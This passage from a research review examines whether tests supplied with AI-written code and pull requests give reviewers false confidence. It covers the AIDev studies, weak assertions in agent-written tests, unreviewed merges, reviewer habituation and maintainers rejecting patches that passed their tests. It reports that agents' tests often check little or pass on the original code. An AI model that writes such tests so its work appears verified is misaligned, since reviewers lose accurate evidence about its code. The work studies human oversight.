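The premise about tests rests mostly on what developers say. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which one professional called testing "the main thing for AI stuff", although he considered manual testing far better than testing by AI. Another worried that code "can look correct but still be insecure". Experiments have not settled the matter. TiCoder's users were more confident, but the difference could be due to chance, and people who used EvoSuite's tests were no surer of having found every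 bug than people who tested by hand. None of the four security experiments compared people with and without tests.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that developers who become more confident in what the tests check become more confident in what they don't check. Passing functional tests give a developer good reason to be more confident that the program works, but not that it is secure. Asare and colleagues' participants rated correctness and security differently, so people evidently distinguish the two to some extent. The professionals who chose between AI-written security patches may have distinguished them less well, if they did take passing tests as proof of security.

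The comparison between an assistant and a test suite is also weaker because a failed test should make people less confident, whereas code from an assistant usually looks finished.

An experimenter could test the missing assumption, that passing functional tests make people more confident in a program's security even though the tests don't check it. Participants would see the same working but insecure programs with and without passing tests, and rate separately how sure they are that each program is correct and that it is secure. Higher security ratings with the tests would support the assumption.

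### What a security test would change

A security test for the connection program would try something that ought to fail, such as connecting to a server whose certificate no trusted organisation has issued:

```java
assertThrows(SSLException.class, () -> connect("impostor.example"));
```

The program with the empty method connects anyway, so this test fails and exposes the mistake. A pass is now evidence of security, because insecure programs are less likely to pass than secure ones. Suppose half of all programs are secure, every secure program passes, and the test catches 60% of the insecure ones. Then 71% of the programs that pass are secure.

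A test that checks whether a program rejects untrusted certificates would have caught three of the 44 programs in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, the ones that trusted every certificate. The other 41 would presumably have passed, but they were insecure too, because none checked that the certificate belonged to the server they were contacting. An attacker with a genuine certificate for their own website could have posed as that server. To catch this, a developer would need another test with a valid certificate issued for a different name. Someone who sees a test called "rejects untrusted certificates" pass might even be more misled than someone who sees only functional tests pass, because the test's name suggests that security has been dealt with.

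Some weaknesses don't affect how a program runs. On the Gmail task, participants wrote the application's secret key into the code or kept it in an unencrypted file. The program behaves the same wherever the key is stored, so a developer would have to find the weakness by reading the code or scanning it with another tool.

Someone also has to think of writing a security test. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals about security, then immediately watched them do small tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that the task description had not mentioned. One of them did so by asking the assistant whether any concerns remained.

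An explicit security test could help by reminding developers about security as well as by catching faults. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), a laboratory study from before AI assistants, suggests that reminders can matter a great deal. None of the participants who thought the study was about programming frameworks believed they needed to store passwords securely, while those who were asked for security took measures to protect the passwords. But a general reminder isn't always enough. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that their code would be judged on security, and still nobody wrote a fully secure program. A test that names a particular attack gives developers more specific guidance.

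Developers could ask the assistant to write security tests, but it may miss the same dangers it missed when writing the code. After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. On the connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 outdated or missing protocol settings and the one program that accepted every certificate, but it added only 42% of the missing server-name checks. On the Gmail task, it never mentioned three other protections that every program lacked. A model that misses a protection when reviewing code would probably not test for it either. Newer models may well catch more, but a developer who doesn't know about a protection can't tell from a list of passing tests whether they cover it.

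## Agent-written pull requests and the tests that come with them

In the security experiments, people asked an assistant for code and decided what to keep. Coding agents now also open pull requests, and GitHub keeps a public record of what each one contained, who commented and whether anyone merged it. These records show what happens outside the laboratory to the tests that agents supply, but not how carefully anyone read those tests.

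Much of the research uses one dataset, AIDev, which collects pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Studies that share this dataset can't independently confirm each other's findings. The dataset ends in the summer of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### How often agents include tests

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). They counted a pull request as containing tests if it added or changed at least one file whose name or folder marked it as a test. The share with tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Codex accounts for much of the rise. It wrote about two thirds of the pull requests, and the share of its pull requests with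 tests rose from 31% in May to 58% in July. Without Codex, the July figure would be about 38%.

The table compares closed pull requests without and with tests. Size and time are medians.

| Agent | Lines changed, without / with tests | Hours until closed, without / with | Merged, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183 / 1,736 | 1.03 / 4.15 | 70.6% / 72.1% |
| Codex | 39 / 133 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 86.2% / 85.2% |
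| Copilot | 49 / 323 | 5.51 / 24.09 | 53.8% / 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139 / 852 | 0.56 / 7.04 | 75.6% / 71.6% |
| Devin | 78 / 335 | 3.43 / 38.72 | 60.6% / 44.1% |

Every agent's pull requests were larger when they included tests, and all but Codex's stayed open longer. Merge rates hardly differed, except that developers merged Devin's pull requests less often when they included tests.

The hours are a poor measure of review time. Copilot opens its pull request before writing any code, so its figures include the time it spent coding. Half of Codex's pull requests with tests closed in under a minute, which is too short to read 133 changed lines. Either someone read the code before the pull request was opened, or nobody read it before merging.

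Merge rates with and without tests are also less consistently similar than the table suggests. Among pull requests linked to a specific issue, such as a bug report, Haque and colleagues found that developers merged 26% of Devin's pull requests with tests and 61% of those without. For Codex the figures were 82% and 93%, while Claude Code and Cursor had higher merge rates with tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 agent-written pull requests that changed program code in Java or Python. Developers had merged 62% of those with test changes and 77% of those without. This comparison pools all the agents, so an agent that often writes tests and seldom gets its work merged could produce the gap even if the tests made no difference.

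With some agents, the tests often change after the pull request opens. Among Devin's closed pull requests with tests, 59% had an original test file that was later changed, compared with 4% of Codex's. A reviewer may have asked for those changes, or the agent may have been fixing a failing test. Haque and colleagues could not reliably tell later human edits from the agent's own.

### What the tests check

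A test file may run a program without checking much about the result. These three tests use the `parse_range` function from the beginning of the report, which should turn "2-5" into the numbers from 2 to 5:

```python
def test_runs():
    parse_range("2-5")

def test_exists():
    assert parse_range("2-5") is not None

def test_value():
    assert parse_range("2-5") == [2, 3, 4, 5]
```

A faulty version that stops at 4 passes the first two tests and fails the third. A summary that lists three passing tests doesn't show that only the third detects this fault.

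Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, used software to classify the checks (assertions) added to test files in the AIDev pull requests. They combined all of a pull request's changes to one test file into a single patch, which gave 86,156 patches. Strong checks compare values, look for a particular error, type or item, or combine several of these. Weak checks establish only that a result exists, that something is true, that one part of the program called another, or that the output matches a stored copy. The software found only weak checks or none in 80.2% of the patches.

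That figure overstates how many of the tests are poor. A patch contains only the changed lines, so renaming a variable in an old test file counts as adding no check, even if the file already has many good assertions. Newly created test files are a fairer measure, because the patch contains the whole file. Among these, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

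The classification also depends on a check's form. If a function can return only true or false, then `assertTrue(isValid("aa_bb"))` checks the entire result, but Banik and colleagues' rules classify it as weak. They also classify a comparison as strong even if its expected output is wrong. The results therefore don't show what share of agents' tests could catch a bug, though they do show that a reviewer learns little from the presence of a test file.

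Developers merged 59.7% of the pull requests whose tests combined several kinds of strong check, compared with 72.6% of those with only weak checks. But the pull requests with stronger tests added about four times as much code and belonged to more popular projects. After adjusting for size, popularity, agent, type of task and programming language, Banik and colleagues found that the strongest tests were associated with 1.28 times the odds of a merge. From a merge rate of 72.6%, that would correspond to an increase to about 77%. Reviewers may value good tests, or agents may write better tests when they also write better code.

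An agent's tests may also fail to check what the change was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes meant to make programs faster or less wasteful. Agents changed tests in more than a third of these fixes, but only one fix in nine included a test of performance. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the original code. Such tests can still show that the fix broke nothing, but not that it improved anything. The study found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged.

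### Who reviews the changes

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull requests of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which had stayed at about 14%.

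Tests were an exception. In projects that merged some work without review, no human reviewed 69% of the agents' pull requests devoted to tests. The figure was 41% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate ranged only from 8% to 14% across types. Agarwal and colleagues give no monthly figures for each type, so the rate for tests may have fallen along with the overall rate.

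One suggestion is that projects save their attention for changes that seem risky. Giving less attention to tests is sensible in the short term, since a bad test can't break the program for its users. But it can later mislead a reviewer who sees it pass and takes that as evidence about a new change. Developers also readily merge pull requests that touch only test files. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that they had merged 430 of 495, or 87%.

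Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The table gives the average share per project over the whole period. For an agent's pull request, they treated the person who started the agent as the author.

| Who reviewed the merged change | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
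| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These figures support opposite conclusions depending on who counts as the author. If it is the person who started the agent, someone else looked at only 25% of the agents' changes, compared with 48% of the human ones. If it is the agent, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agents rises to 66%. For the tests supplied with a change, who counts as the author matters less than what the person who started the agent did. Someone who asks an agent for a program knows what they want and may be well placed to spot a wrong expected output, but they may also want to be finished.

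### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in AIDev. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

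Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation best, meaning that reviewers inspect code less after many good experiences. They point out that reviewers who began approving more also tended to comment less (correlation −0.56), and argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have kept inspecting just as closely. But approvals usually need fewer comments than requests for changes, so if agents had started writing better code, reviewers would have approved more and commented less without being any less careful.

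Some of the other evidence is harder to explain by better agents alone. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, and the typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent. When Yu and colleagues divided the results by agent, only Copilot's increase was clearly larger than chance would produce. They did not measure whether the code was correct, so their results don't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

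The account of human review improving and the account of it weakening may both be right. Agarwal and colleagues counted how often anyone reviewed a change, mostly in later months, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers decided. A project can start reviewing every agent-written pull request while its reviewers approve more of them. Fewer comments alone don't establish that people read less, as with the drop in comments on tests after some projects adopted GitHub Actions.

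### Why merge rates don't measure detection

It is tempting to treat similar merge rates with and without tests as a sign that tests make no difference to reviewers. But a merge rate mixes the quality of the code with the quality of the review. Let w be the share of pull requests that are wrong, H the detection rate, and F the share of correct pull requests that reviewers reject. If reviewers merge everything they don't reject, the merge rate is

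w(1 − H) + (1 − w)(1 − F)

Repository records supply the total but none of the three quantities behind it. Two invented groups of 100 pull requests show how much the total can hide:

| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pull requests | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong ones merged | 12 | 15 |
| Correct ones merged | 63 of 70 | 60 of 80 |
| Merge rate | 75% | 75% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 25% |

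In this invented example, developers merge 75 pull requests in each group, but reviewers catch far fewer of the wrong ones when the pull requests include tests. Other invented numbers could give the same merge rate while showing that tests help reviewers catch more of them.

Actual merge rates are even harder to interpret. If a reviewer finds a bug and merges the change after the agent fixes it, the record shows a merge even though the reviewer caught the bug. A correct change may stay unmerged because someone else has already solved the problem or the project doesn't want the feature. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said their willingness to spend time on an AI-written change depended on its scope, whether its rationale was clear, and whether a responsive person took responsibility for it. They also wanted validation beyond the automatic checks.

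Changes in merge rates over time don't show how well reviewers detect errors. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates rose for some kinds of task and fell for others. It suggests that the increases may reflect better agents or prompts, and that the decreases may reflect stricter reviewers or harder work. To measure detection, researchers need to identify which changes were wrong, for example by tracing bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them or having experts examine a sample.

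### Maintainers judge patches that passed their tests

In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades each attempt by running tests. Most had passed those tests. Five models released by the end of 2025 wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

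The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks or see test results, but they knew the patches had passed a grader built from tests. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving a main reason.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68%. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with earlier decisions, about what is good enough. The researchers therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

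The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 patches, the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be between about 54% and 81%, so a model with 34% approval would have an adjusted score between 42% and 63%. The researchers also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The AI-written ones still scored roughly half as high as they did with the automated grader, so minor differences of taste can't explain the whole gap.

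The rejections don't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. Maintainers chose among three main reasons:

- the patch didn't solve the problem or contained bugs
- it broke other code
- its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions

Only the first two concern functional correctness, so maintainers rejected more of the passing patches than they considered functionally wrong. The mix of reasons for rejection also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at their main function. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers objected only to their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than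 Anthropic's models.

The functional failures matter most for human oversight because maintainers reported them even though they knew the patches had passed the tests. Passing tests evidently don't stop experts from looking for problems. But every maintainer knew about the passes, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more faults without that knowledge. Nor did anyone establish how many faults they missed. The maintainers were also paid, with a bonus if colleagues rated their reviews highly, which may have made them more careful than usual.

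The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, covering 27 issues. A maintainer would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues. Failing the tests was therefore a good reason to reject a patch here, and much stronger evidence than passing them. But people had checked this benchmark's tests to remove ones that reject valid solutions, and tests that an agent writes along with its own code have had no such check.

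The agents also had only one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. The researchers expect that better prompts or feedback could fix many of the problems. Their result therefore shows how far a pass can be trusted on a first submission, and is little guide to what the models could achieve with help.

### What reviewers say they require

The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* were less willing to accept tests as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. The table shows what they said most often convinces them they have checked each kind of change enough to approve it.

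| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Forty-four people chose tests for human-written changes and their own reasoning for AI-written ones, while six did the reverse. About half gave the same answer for both. Each person could choose only one answer, so those who chose reasoning may still want tests.

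When asked how they check complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect tests for AI-written changes, compared with 52.1% for human-written ones. Only 15.0% said they trust AI-written code if its tests pass. Respondents seem to use tests to investigate a change, but don't treat passing tests as sufficient reason to approve it. This is a careful way to use supplied tests, since running and reading them can expose a fault even when a pass proves little.

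Of the respondents, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if part of it seemed probably fine but they couldn't verify that part in time, while 19.4% said they would block a human-written change in the same situation. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including shallow tests. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

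The survey made the comparison between AI and human authors explicit, which may have encouraged respondents to describe a difference. Experiments that varied only the authorship label found mixed effects on how people review code. But survey respondents could also consider what usually comes with the label, such as a contributor who can't explain the code.

### Stated caution and actual checking

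Some of the survey's respondents came from the same kind of projects that Yu and colleagues studied, because the survey's researchers emailed invitations to reviewers from AIDev. Their answers are hard to reconcile with the records from 2025, in which developers merged half of the agents' changes without review and regular reviewers approved more as time went on. Respondents may be unusually conscientious, since they chose to answer a long questionnaire about code review. The dates also differ, and by early 2026 human review of agents' changes had become about as common as review of changes written by people, which better fits the caution respondents reported. But a record that someone reviewed a change doesn't show whether they reasoned through its critical cases.

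Only about a quarter of respondents to the November 2026 survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said they use unit tests to check AI-written code. Respondents who said they read code carefully also reported accepting fewer programs that later turned out to have bugs (correlation −0.53). Both measures are self-reported, so people who like to think of themselves as careful may also have forgotten some of their mistakes. Only about one in ten respondents with up to seven years of programming experience said they thoroughly read every line before running the code, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

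The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. Some read every generated file before running anything, while others relied almost entirely on what they could see on the screen. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the application, and three couldn't find the relevant code. One developer accepted output he doubted because rejecting it would have wasted the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and he planned to fix any bugs later. Better tests might not have helped him, since he already suspected a problem.

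Another developer described a routine for large projects in which Claude writes the code, then the unit tests, and then opens the pull request. He checks the result by hand before merging it, but the value of that check depends on how thorough it is. One survey respondent merged a change after only skimming it because the model had confidently listed the edge cases its code supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the respondent wrote. A list of passing tests with reassuring names could have a similar effect, though a reviewer can at least run the tests.

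General habits can also be a poor guide to what people do on a particular task. In O'Brien and colleagues' study of scientists who program, 28.7% said they use unit tests at least about half the time in their work. But only 2.8% of their accounts of checking AI output mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% mentioned asking a colleague. The researchers counted phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code, so they may have missed a few automated tests. Many of the tasks were also small, such as changing the colours of a chart, and hardly needed a test suite.

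*VeeReview* (2026) cites a 2015 study, from before AI assistants, in which Beller and colleagues found that developers test less than they believe they do. Surveys of reviewers may therefore overstate how much checking AI-written code receives, even when people answer honestly.
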